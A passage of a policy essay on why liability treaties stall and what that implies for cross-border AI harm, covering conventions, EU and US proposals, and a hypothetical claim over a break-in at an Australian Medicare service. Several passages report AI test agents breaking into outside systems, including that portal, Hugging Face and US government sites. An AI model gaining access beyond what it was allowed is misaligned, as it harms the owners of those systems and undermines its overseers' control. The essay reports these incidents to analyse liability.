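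The Basel Protocol covers damage from hazardous waste that crosses borders. It makes the exporting side strictly liable until the disposer takes over the waste. It needs twenty parties to enter into force and has twelve, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage*. The State of Palestine was the last to join, in 2019.

Seven of the twelve states that joined are in sub-Saharan Africa, and none is European. Ten European states signed, including France, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but none ratified. Much as with the Hamburg Rules, the states that expected to be harmed joined, while those whose companies would have to pay mostly did not. Nearly every state belongs to the parent Basel Convention, but having an existing institution was not enough to change this.

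### A narrow text with a low threshold

UNCITRAL and the CMI, which produced the Rotterdam Rules, have since had a quicker result with the Beijing Convention. It obliges its members to recognise a court's sale of a ship to pay the owner's debts, because the buyer needs other countries to accept that the old mortgages are gone. The convention covers little else and leaves the conduct of the sale largely to national law.

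The Beijing Convention needed three ratifications, and got them from El Salvador, Barbados and Spain. UNCITRAL's *The Beijing Convention on the Judicial Sale of Ships Enters into Force* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 17 February 2026, little more than three years after its adoption. UNCITRAL has since recorded that Panama ratified the convention and that the EU approved it. It takes effect for the EU on 15 December. Fenech, writing as the CMI's president in *Entry into Force of the Beijing Convention* (2026), called its progress "remarkable".

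The Beijing Convention entered into force quickly, mainly because it needed only three ratifications. With the same threshold, the Rotterdam Rules would have entered into force in February 2015, for Spain, Togo and Congo, and Spain would have had to leave the treaty system that its neighbours use. The low threshold is harmless in the Beijing Convention because a state gives up no older treaty to join, and because a buyer benefits as soon as the country where the ship is registered recognises the sale. BIMCO (2026) reported that shipowners' bodies also support the convention, and lenders as well as buyers benefit from the certainty that a sale will be recognised. Whether the convention will matter depends on the other signatories, including China, which hosted the first signing but has not ratified.

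### What nine cases can show

Nine treaties are too few to separate the possible causes, and the treaties are not independent of each other. The HNS Convention copies the oil regime, the nuclear treaties share the same main principles, and many of the same European governments decided whether to join most of the nine. The list also leaves out treaties that negotiators abandoned before adoption, which may have had the same clauses as the successful ones.

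The cases still rule out some simple claims. Montreal and the 1992 oil conventions show that a replacement can attract most of the old treaty's members. The oil regime spread without the United States. Lugano shows that a low threshold for entry into force does not by itself attract members, and HNS shows that insurance certificates and a fund do not guarantee quick entry into force.

A weaker pattern is that the treaties with many members either offered states compensation or access to reactors, or let them join without giving anything up. This is easy to see in hindsight, and someone who knew the outcomes could probably find another pattern that fits as well. Coordinated joining by European states may be one. Groups of them joined the treaties on air carriage in 2004, nuclear liability in 2021 and chemicals in 2026 on the same day or at the same meeting, so that none had to go first. Nobody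 has organised anything similar for the Rotterdam Rules.

The HNS Convention will soon provide a modest test of the first pattern. From 29 November 2027, its fund will be able to compensate victims, but for pollution it will cover mainly damage in member states. If small coastal states joined the oil funds for this kind of coverage, they will probably start joining the HNS Convention too, even though no large spill has prompted them to.

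## What law and proposals exist for AI harm across borders

No treaty in force determines who pays when an AI system built in one country harms someone in another. A few treaties would apply anyway, because they cover an activity whatever the cause of the accident. Under one of them, a tanker's owner is liable for an oil spill whether a person or a computer was steering. These treaties don't cover most of the harm that AI could do.

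In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model. If the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the patient can sue the firm at home. It is much less clear whether the American developer owes the patient anything. The patient would also have to work out which court could hear a claim against the developer, and whether an American court would enforce the judgment. If the local firm has no money, the patient's compensation depends on recovering from the developer.

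The patient's government could not normally claim compensation from the United States either. Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers to other states for its own breaches of international law. A private company's conduct counts as the state's only in limited cases, such as when the company acts on the state's instructions. States can agree to accept more responsibility, as they did in a 1972 convention on damage by space objects. Under that convention, the country that launches a satellite pays for damage on the ground even if a private company owns the satellite. The sea-cargo treaties instead set what one private party owes another, as do most proposals on AI liability.

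### The Council of Europe's framework convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention binds states, and a victim cannot use it to sue a company.

Suppose an employer in Norway screens job applicants with an AI system that rejects people because of their ethnic origin. Under article 14, Norway would have to make sure that somebody documents how the system works and is used, and that rejected applicants can get enough information to contest the decision and can complain to an authority. The article does not specify whether the employer or the developer should compensate them, or how much. It requires remedies only for violations of human rights, and only as far as a state's other international obligations already require them. Article 9 adds a duty to ensure "accountability and responsibility"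 for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but leaves each state to decide what that means.

States also decide whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies, as Norway has declared it will, or to take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen to do. The EU intends to rely on its AI Act, which lets regulators fine a developer, but the fines do not go to the people the developer harmed.

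The convention leaves out national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception has become more important now that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly gained access to outside organisations during tests, an episode that Jahangir (2026) discusses with European policy specialists in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The convention would probably cover a break-in that exposed medical records, but it might not cover one that only interrupted a company's business for a week.

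The convention takes effect just over three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists twenty states and the EU as signatories. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe, and the others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. By October 2026 only the EU had ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

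The EU counts towards the five required ratifications but not towards the three that must come from members of the Council of Europe, since it is not a member. None of the EU's member states is listed separately. Unless that changes, the three will have to come from countries such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. If four signatories, including at least three Council members, all ratified in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

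Adding liability rules by amending the convention would be slow, because every party has to accept an amendment before it takes effect for any of them. But the preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, so negotiators could write a separate liability protocol for states that wanted one. China and India took no part in the drafting, so once the convention is in force, they could join only if every existing party agreed.

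### Europe withdrew one directive and revised another

The EU came closer to settling who pays for AI harm. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims who sued for negligence. It would have kept fault as the basis of liability but changed what the victim had to prove.

Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly rejects a house buyer's loan application, and the buyer loses a deposit because of this. To win damages, the buyer would normally have to prove that the bank or the developer was careless, that the carelessness led to the rejection, and that the rejection caused the loss. The second is the hardest to prove. The buyer may be able to show that the developer trained the system on poor data, but hardly anyone can trace how that data produced a particular answer.

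The directive would have let the court presume that the carelessness caused the system's answer, if it was reasonably likely to have influenced that answer. The buyer would still have had to prove the carelessness and the loss, and the bank or developer could have tried to rebut the presumption. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people for credit, the presumption would not have applied if the defendant showed that the buyer could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link.

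The proposal would also have let a court order the developer or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose relevant records if the claim was plausible and the claimant had already made a proportionate effort to get them. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the duty in question.

Even so, victims would have had to prove more under the Commission's proposal than cargo owners do under the Hamburg Rules, which presume the carrier was at fault. Courts would have presumed carelessness only against a defendant that withheld evidence.

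In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally withdrew it later that year. Business groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough. The announcement came in the same week that the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European technology regulation in a speech in Paris, and some critics suspected a connection. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, since the proposal had made little progress in more than two years.

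The argument revived after the incidents with AI agents. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Jahangir in October 2026 that several members of the European Parliament thought the law did not fully protect the public or European businesses when a large AI company's experiments went wrong. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. The two sides are partly addressing different problems. The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Enforcement may well prevent some accidents, but it does not compensate anyone for the rest.

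The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, fills part of the gap. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, so a victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is still responsible for it.

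Its most useful feature for cross-border claims is the list of people a victim can sue. Suppose a heating controller made in China runs an AI model from an American developer, and the model lets the controller overheat and burn down a house in Germany. The owner can sue the Chinese manufacturer, the company that imported the controller into the EU and, if the model was a defective component, the American developer. Each is liable to the owner for the whole loss. The owner therefore has a defendant in the EU, the importer, which can try to recover the money from the others. A purely digital product may have no importer, so the user of a faulty app could still have to pursue a foreign company.

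The directive has its own versions of the two devices in the withdrawn proposal. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breach of privacy, so the house buyer who lost the deposit cannot claim under it. Nor can a company whose systems an AI agent enters during a test, because the company is not an individual and because the developer had not yet put the model on the market. The members of Parliament complained about much the same gap.

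### American bills that would make developers liable

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI harm, so most claims depend on state law. The most far-reaching proposal is the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. On its face, this covers an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer while trying to complete another task, but presumably not one that does so because its user told it to.

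Holding a developer liable for what its model does, without proof of a particular lapse, would come close to strict liability, though how close would depend on the defences in the final text. In early December 2026 the Act was still a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. It had two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

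Two other proposals address the same problem. In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan had drafted a "CLAIM Act" to make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by AI agents. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, borrows from product liability instead and would make developers liable for defective designs and failing to warn of dangers.

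The LEAD Act's definitions show how hard it can be to identify the responsible company. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* says a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a product, and a deployer is anyone who uses or operates one, including a developer. If the Southeast Asian chatbot firm retrained the American model on medical texts, it could be both a developer and a deployer, and the original developer would still be a developer.

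None of these bills would automatically protect people abroad. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress indicates otherwise. A foreign patient might overcome this by arguing that the developer's mistakes happened in California. But judges can also dismiss a case that a foreign court seems better placed to hear, and they give less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of court than to an American's.

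### Enforcing a judgment in the developer's country

If a victim wins at home but the developer has no assets there, a court in a country where it does have assets must agree to enforce the judgment before the victim can collect. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention requires its members to enforce one another's civil and commercial judgments if the case had one of the links to the original court listed in article 5. The convention took effect in September 2023, and its members include the United Kingdom, Ukraine and the EU except Denmark. The United States signed it in 2022 but had not ratified it by the end of 2025, and China had not signed it by then.

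For harm outside a contract, the main link covers only judgments on death, physical injury or damage to tangible property, and only if the act that directly caused the harm occurred in the country whose court gave the judgment. It is not enough that the victim was hurt there.

Suppose a French company runs a diagnostic AI system from France for a hospital in Manchester. The system misses a tumour, and the patient, who has no contract with the company, wins damages from it in an English court. When the patient tries to enforce the judgment in France, the company can argue that anything it did wrong happened in France. If the French court agrees, the patient cannot rely on this link to enforce the judgment.

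The convention would still cover the English judgment if the company had argued the case in England without disputing the court's jurisdiction, or if the claim arose from the work of a branch it had there. The patient could also sue in France to begin with, or ask a French court to enforce the English judgment under ordinary French law, since the convention only sets a minimum. The convention is therefore weakest when the company acts in one country and the injury happens in another, which is the situation that makes AI harm a cross-border problem.

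The requirement of tangible property also excludes a great deal. An agent that empties a bank account or wipes a company's files damages nothing tangible. The convention does not cover defamation or privacy at all. Tran recalls an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. He did not go ahead, but if he had won in Australia, the convention could not have helped him collect in the United States even if both countries had belonged to it. (It excludes the carriage of goods and nuclear damage as well.)

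American absence from the convention matters less because most American states already enforce foreign money judgments under their own statutes, if the foreign court had jurisdiction over the defendant and its procedure was fair. A victim will probably find it harder to win the case than to enforce the judgment. The convention doesn't help with winning, because it leaves each country to decide when a developer is liable.

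### Strict liability, channelling and pooled funds

Tran looks for a model in other fields where harm is large or crosses borders, including nuclear power, vaccine injuries and financial crises. Tran describes what each could contribute but does not design a treaty, because the political obstacles to one are so large.

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness in a system that even its developer may not fully understand. Developers would also have a reason to take precautions that no regulator had thought of. Tran takes most seriously the objection that there may be some AI behaviour nobody could predict or prevent, and that strict liability for it might slow the industry without making it any safer. That is a real drawback, but somebody bears the loss under any rule, and a victim would have been even less able than the developer to prevent it.

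Channelling would copy the nuclear conventions, under which victims can sue only the reactor's operator. Tran doubts that this would work for AI, and calls the choice of a responsible party "arguably bordering on the practically infeasible". A nuclear operator is a large company with a fixed site. The closest equivalent in AI is the deployer, which may be a start-up in a poor country, unable to pay for a serious accident. Tran also notes that Germany and Austria objected to channelling when the Paris Convention was being drafted, because it protects careless suppliers from claims.

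A pooled compensation fund could pay for harm that is hard to trace to any one company. The nuclear system again offers a model, with several layers of funding. According to Tran, the Paris system backs the operator's €700 million of insurance with at least €500 million from national funds and €300 million from the member states jointly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international schemes also compensated people injured by vaccines, regardless of fault, in countries whose courts and insurers could not have handled the claims.

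Tran sees a problem with using public money to cover AI harm. Governments wanted people vaccinated quickly, which justified sharing the risk. Most AI development is private business, so a taxpayer-backed fund would make the public cover the losses while companies kept the profits. This objection is much weaker against a fund financed by the industry, like the one oil receivers pay into for tanker spills.

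Negotiators of almost any version would have to define the "AI incident" that triggers payment, which is harder than recognising a reactor accident, and set a compulsory level of insurance. A high level could shut out countries with little capital or a weak insurance market, but if each state set its own level, victims' compensation would depend on where the accident happened. Insurers have begun to sell cover for losses from chatbot errors, so a market exists for small and measurable harm. Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make agreement on anything larger very difficult.

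### Capped liability for catastrophes

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a more definite scheme for a much smaller class of events. It would make the developers of the most advanced models strictly liable to third parties for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and would leave other harm to ordinary law. A law might identify these events by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, whether they affected critical infrastructure, or whether they involved chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

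Only the developer would be liable, which answers Tran's worry about small deployers. Trout chooses the developer because it can usually prevent an accident at the lowest cost. Users become less able to prevent one as models become more autonomous and developers come to know more than users about how the models behave. The argument is strong for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, but weaker for one that anyone can download, because a deployer could strip out the safeguards, cause a disaster and face no claims from the victims.

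The developer's liability would have a cap, and insurance up to the cap would be compulsory. Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits developers' liability, so a cap is less of a gift to them than it looks. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $300 billion of damage, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The average harm to others is $300 million a year, but the risk costs the developer an average of only $50 million, because it can't lose more than it owns. With a cap of $200 billion and full insurance, a premium that just covered the risk would be $200 million a year. The developer would have four times as much reason to reduce the danger, and it would pay the premium every year, whether or not the damage occurred.

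That last point matters because the companies most inclined to underestimate a danger are also likely to move fastest. When an insurer sets the price, its estimate of the danger replaces the developer's optimistic one. Trout thinks raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers reduce their activity rather than take more care.

It is doubtful that anyone would sell that much insurance. The three nuclear layers that Tran describes total €1.5 billion, less than a hundredth of $200 billion. Trout expects insurers to pool their capacity and would have the government cover risks that remain uninsurable, as American law does for nuclear accidents and terrorism. If the private market covered only a small part of the cap, the scheme would depend mainly on that public guarantee.

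Trout also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. They would have almost no past claims to base premiums on, so they would have to study how accidents might happen, inspect developers and press for safer practices. American nuclear insurers do this, and the nuclear industry's own inspection body has considerable power. It once got a utility's chief executive removed by showing the board warnings that management had ignored. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a single industry whose plants change slowly. Inspectors would have much less time to study an AI model before it was replaced.

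The proposal is for national law and does not discuss a treaty. If the United States adopted it, a foreign victim would benefit only if the statute let people outside the country bring claims. A developer based elsewhere would be covered only if its home country passed the same law.

### A framework first and protocols later

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) proposes that states reach agreement on AI in two stages, first concluding a broad framework convention and then negotiating protocols with detailed obligations. Governments dealt with damage to the ozone layer in the same two stages. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them to little more than cooperation and research, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals responsible. The paper does not propose a particular rule on who pays for harm caused by AI.

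The usual criticism of framework conventions is that states join a vague initial agreement and never adopt the specific duties meant to follow. Villalobos and Maas therefore favour a hybrid that would include specific duties from the start on subjects where states already agree. Liability would probably have to wait for a later protocol, because neither the EU nor the United States has settled the question at home.

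The delay would give insurers and courts more experience with AI claims, and a government that disliked the liability rules could stay in the main treaty without them. The Council of Europe's convention already allows for additions of this kind, but it needs four more ratifications before it takes effect.

But a popular parent treaty does not guarantee that many states will join its liability protocol, as the Basel Protocol on hazardous waste shows.

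## How far the shipping record applies to an AI liability treaty

The cargo treaties stalled because some groups expected to lose from them and many governments were waiting for others to join. A comparison with AI therefore has to start by identifying the equivalent groups and governments. Most of the companies that build the leading AI models are American or Chinese. Nearly every other country mainly imports AI, so foreign models will probably harm its people more often than its own models harm foreigners.

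### Who would gain and who would pay

American officials disagree about liability. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed giving AI companies a "liability exemption — which is what they are asking for" (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight at the time, and the FBI's director suggested that the bureau would pursue only people who build models to commit crimes.

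Bessent opposes the demand he was describing, so he may have overstated it. If he is right, developers want roughly what British shipowners had before 1924, except that Congress would grant it, whereas the shipowners wrote it into their own contracts. Tucker compares the coming argument to the one over Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. Congress later barred American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that Section 230 would have blocked in an American case. A similar law for AI would prevent foreign victims who won in their own courts from collecting in the United States.

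The United States was also cautious under President Biden, when it helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, found that American officials wanted the treaty to cover only governments' use of AI. They did not want to commit to rules for companies before Congress had decided how to regulate them. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the American request for flexibility on companies' duties, although none of them has an AI industry close to America's in size. Many EU governments also preferred wide membership to an ambitious text, partly because the EU's own AI Act would bind them anyway. Like the cargo-owning states at Hamburg, states that import AI therefore do not form a bloc.

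China took no part in those talks, and its position is harder to infer than its interests. A treaty would require its developers to pay foreign victims, but could also protect its businesses and public, which use a great deal of AI. China joined the Montreal Convention on air travel, but it stayed out of the treaties on nuclear power and sea cargo and wrote similar rules into its own law. It seems more likely to take the second approach with AI liability.

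Among importers, Australia has gone further than most. In November 2026 its government announced an AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It also accepted a recommendation to consider making it a crime for a company to develop a model that causes harm if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. These measures punish developers but give private victims no right to compensation.

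Companies that deploy someone else's model are in much the same position as freight forwarders under the Rotterdam Rules. Their customers can sue them, and their contract with the developer may limit what they can recover from it. These companies have good reason to support a treaty that places liability on the developer and to oppose one that places it on them.

The victims are the least organised group. By September OpenAI had told "dozens of third parties" about adverse activity by its models, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Those third parties have little in common except that OpenAI's models affected them, and some may want to stay on good terms with the company. Hugging Face, an AI platform that OpenAI's agents broke into, has chosen not to sue, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology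 Review.

Insurers have so far taken on the risks they can measure, and Tran notes that private insurance works best when liability is simple and the harm is foreseeable and bounded. A treaty could make liability simpler, so some insurers might support one, as the shipowners' protection and indemnity clubs supported the Rotterdam Rules. Trout suggests that developers could also insure one another through a mutual, as American nuclear utilities do. Such a mutual might well oppose stricter liability, as the shipowners' clubs opposed the Hamburg Rules.

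Publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be the most determined opponents. They earn little or nothing from each copy, cannot recall it and do not see how people use it. A company that sells access to its own model could treat liability as a business expense, but the same liability might lead these publishers to stop releasing models. This is a guess based on their incentives, though American ports held up the Rotterdam Rules with a narrower objection.

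### Sea cargo was once lopsided too

Most trading states now both send and receive cargo, which limits how much any of them can lose from a new rule. Suppose that each year carriers from country A damage 50 units' worth of country B's goods, and carriers from B damage 40 units' worth of A's. If a treaty makes carriers pay for half the damage, A's carriers pay 25 and its cargo owners receive 20, so A loses 5 overall.

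Suppose A's AI developers cause 50 units of harm in B, while B's developers cause only 2 in A. Under the same rule, A's developers pay 25 and victims in A receive 1, so A loses 24. Its developers could pass some of that on to customers in B through higher prices, but A would still have much less reason to join than in the cargo case.

This difference between the two fields applies only to shipping after about 1970. Before the First World War, exporters in the United States, Australia and New Zealand depended mainly on British ships. Britain nevertheless passed a law based on the Hague Rules before any other large state, under pressure from its own merchants and the dominions. The years from 1890 to 1924 may therefore be a better guide to an AI liability treaty than the Hamburg and Rotterdam negotiations.

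The equivalent today would be pressure from within the United States, which also has many victims. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents tried to get into American government sites. American businesses that build on other companies' models also have an interest in recovering their losses from developers. But British carriers gave way when their government was ready to introduce a compulsory law, whereas the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Australia was also able to press its case at imperial conferences in London, but it has no comparable forum in Washington today.

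### Which causes of delay would return

States would probably wait for the United States to join again, but for a more basic reason. In cargo law they waited because American membership would make the rules more uniform. With AI, the companies, their records and most of their money are in the United States. Twenty importing states could bring a treaty into force among themselves, but it would apply to few claims because they sell one another little frontier AI. The oil conventions worked without the United States because a foreign tanker has to enter a member's port, whereas an AI agent can reach a member's computers without anyone's permission.

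An AI liability treaty would also meet resistance to changing who bears a loss, and that resistance could be stronger than it was in shipping. The Hamburg Rules would mainly have moved costs from one insurer to another. Much AI harm now falls on people and agencies with no insurance against it, so a strict rule would impose new costs on developers. The nearest precedent is the Basel Protocol on hazardous waste, which most of the states whose companies would pay have not joined.

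Cargo insurers and carriers resisted new shipping rules partly to defend a century of case law. AI has hardly any case law, so a liability treaty would not face that source of resistance for now. That will change as courts decide claims and insurers write policies around the decisions.

Lack of political interest is less of an obstacle to an AI liability treaty than it was to the shipping conventions. Belgium's government took more than ten years to ratify the 1968 cargo protocol. Australia's government, by contrast, reviewed the Medicare breach and announced a regulator within seven weeks of making the breach public, even though the prime minister called its direct effects "minor". But political attention does not guarantee agreement, as the slow progress of the nuclear treaties after Chernobyl shows.

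States also have no older AI liability treaty to leave, so a government that joined a new one would not have to give up rules it shared with its trading partners, as states joining the Hamburg Rules did. But negotiators would have no existing text to amend. In 1968, shipping negotiators could raise the limit of liability and leave the rest of the Hague Rules alone. AI negotiators would have to define the developer, the deployer and the harm before they could discuss a limit.

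Countries' freedom to join an AI liability treaty without giving up established laws will not last long. The EU has already revised its Product Liability Directive, and Australia plans to legislate in 2027. Once companies, courts and insurers have adjusted to such laws, each country will have something to lose by switching, as China and India now do in cargo law. States can also copy the parts of the EU directive they like and then see less need for a treaty, roughly as the Nordic countries did with the Hamburg Rules.

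The cargo treaties hardly faced the problem of rapid technological change. The container was the largest change in sea trade in the twentieth century, and one clause in the 1968 protocol dealt with it. The Council of Europe began talks on its AI treaty in the spring of 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared. Within two years after the treaty opened for signature, AI agents were breaking into outside systems during the kind of testing that the treaty mostly exempts. Hoxtell describes the general difficulty as the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators cannot tell early on what a technology will do, and by the time they can, the habits around it are hard to change. Even the Montreal Convention, which spread faster than any other liability treaty, took more than four years to enter into force.

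### Why the comparison might mislead

There is a good argument that the history of the cargo treaties, including the stalled Hamburg and Rotterdam Rules, doesn't apply to AI liability at all. The Hague Rules regulate a contract between two parties who chose to deal with each other and usually have insurance. Someone whose computer an AI agent breaks into has agreed to nothing and may never have used AI. Stone emphasizes this difference. On this view, liability for oil spills and reactor accidents is the right model.

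Shipping provisions such as package limits and fire defences don't suggest how a court should treat a chatbot's medical advice. The way governments responded to the shipping rules is more relevant to an AI treaty, because treaties on harm to strangers have stalled too. Neither the Lugano Convention nor the Basel Protocol has entered into force. Several governments stayed out of Lugano because they were waiting for others to join, as Norway later did with the Rotterdam Rules.

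Much AI harm also passes through contracts. A hospital or bank that uses a model accepts the developer's standard terms, which typically cap what the developer owes. If the bank compensates a customer for the model's mistake, the cap may stop it from recovering the money from the developer. Small deployers, like the merchants of Dunedin in 1896, have little power to change those terms. Article 3(8) of the Hague Rules offers a precedent for protecting them, since it voids clauses that cut the carrier's liability below the minimum. Volume contracts under the Rotterdam Rules suggest that large customers would ask for an exception to a similar rule in an AI treaty.

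### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending in an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. The article draws on emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament. Researchers use the service to look up aggregate figures on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

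The agent read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information. The company's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

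The government has not announced a civil claim, so the rest of this example is hypothetical. The obvious claimant is the Australian government, whose loss is mainly the cost of investigating the breach and securing the portal. Stone asked officials for the amount, but nobody could give one. Patients have no apparent claim, because the agent seems not to have touched their records. Since 2025 Australians have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but only if they were intentional or reckless.

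An Australian court could probably hear the government's case, since the damage occurred in Australia. It would then have to decide where the wrong took place, because Australian courts apply the law of that place. The server was in Australia, which favors applying Australian law. OpenAI could argue that any carelessness was in how its staff set up the test, which presumably happened in California.

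Negligence is the natural claim under Australian law, but courts there are reluctant to award damages to a stranger for purely financial loss, and a test file does almost no damage. Trespass, the old claim for interfering with someone's property, fits the facts better, though how it applies to remote access by software is unsettled. Product liability law does not help, because nobody had supplied the agent to a customer.

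Criminal law has a different gap. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told Information Age that AI agents are "a poor fit" for the offence of unauthorised access. An agent cannot legally hold an intention, so a prosecutor has to prove that the company had one. In November the prime minister did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

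The government could instead sue in the United States under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute. A large advantage is that victims can recover the cost of responding to a break-in if the loss is at least $5,000 within a year, and a few days of specialists' time would exceed that. But the access has to be intentional, and Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "pretty hard" to attribute an agent's intentions to the company. Another former official thought prosecutors might act against reckless testing, but the statute's provision on reckless damage still requires intentional access.

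If Australia somehow won damages at home, collecting them would be easier than winning them. California enforces most foreign judgments for money but not foreign fines or penalties, so the planned regulator could collect its penalties only from assets within Australia's reach. In practice, OpenAI would probably pay either damages or penalties. It has roughly 75 staff in Australia, according to a commercial directory that Stone cites, and has retained a lobbying firm there since July. Australia also has some leverage over the industry because the breach has increased scrutiny of data centre approvals, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

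A treaty might or might not improve Australia's position. The table is based on an invented response cost of A$500,000 and the assumption that Australia and the United States both belong to the treaty.

| Hypothetical treaty | Likely recovery |
|---|---|
| Courts and judgments only | Nothing, unless Australia can win under existing law |
| Strict liability for catastrophes, as Trout proposes | Nothing |
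| Strict liability for death, injury and property damage | Almost nothing |
| Presumed fault, covering financial loss | A$500,000, unless OpenAI proves it took reasonable precautions |
| Strict liability, covering the cost of responding | A$500,000 |

In the fourth row, OpenAI would find it hard to prove that it took reasonable precautions. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that disconnecting the computer from the internet would have been enough. OpenAI could answer that the task required online research, but it would still have to explain why the agent lacked the usual safeguards and why nobody noticed for almost two months.

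Which losses the treaty covers matters more than anything else in the table. The choice between strict liability and presumed fault makes little difference to Australia, and a liability limit would make none unless it was very low. In the 400-kilogram crate example, by contrast, the limit removed nearly all of the claim.

Australia may not need a treaty for a case like this. Its parliament could make developers liable for the cost of responding to a break-in, and a Californian court would probably enforce the resulting award. A treaty would be worth more to the patient in Tran's example of the Southeast Asian chatbot, because the patient's country may have a small market and courts that American judges are slower to trust. The governments that would gain most from a treaty therefore have the least power to get the United States to negotiate one.

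The case also reverses an assumption in the Hague Rules, under which the receiver notifies the carrier of hidden damage because the receiver is the first to see it. Here the developer knew first, and it told the victim about a month later, 84 days after the breach. The developer also held nearly all the evidence. American state laws would not have required a report. According to *Media Monitor*, California, New York and Illinois require one only for incidents that kill or injure more than 50 people, cause over $1 billion in damage, or involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risk.

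### How much a first treaty should settle

A narrow treaty could require developers to notify foreign victims promptly, keep the relevant logs and share them. This would have helped Australia before anyone argued about fault, and OpenAI already publishes reports of such incidents voluntarily. However, the treaty would not compensate victims.

A slightly broader treaty could also make developers pay for computer break-ins by their AI agents. The victim, the computer and the repair bill are usually easy to identify, and Tran thinks private insurers handle that kind of harm best. People who lose a job or a loan because of a biased system would have to wait for a later protocol, which could take a long time, as the Basel Protocol shows.

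A narrow first text might also lock in a poor bargain for decades. Negotiators added the nautical fault defence to the Harter bill overnight in 1893, and China's 2026 code still contains it. Developers might accept liability for break-ins in return for a low limit, and that limit could still apply in the 2060s. Negotiators could make the treaty expire after ten years unless its members renew it, but insurers would then have trouble pricing any risk that might outlast it.

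A comprehensive treaty gives negotiators more to trade. At Hamburg, a group of five governments could exchange the nautical fault defence for almost unbreakable liability limits because both were under negotiation. But breadth also gives opponents more to object to. The Rotterdam Rules had ninety-six articles, so nearly every government and industry could find something to dislike, and a single provision was enough for American ports to oppose them.

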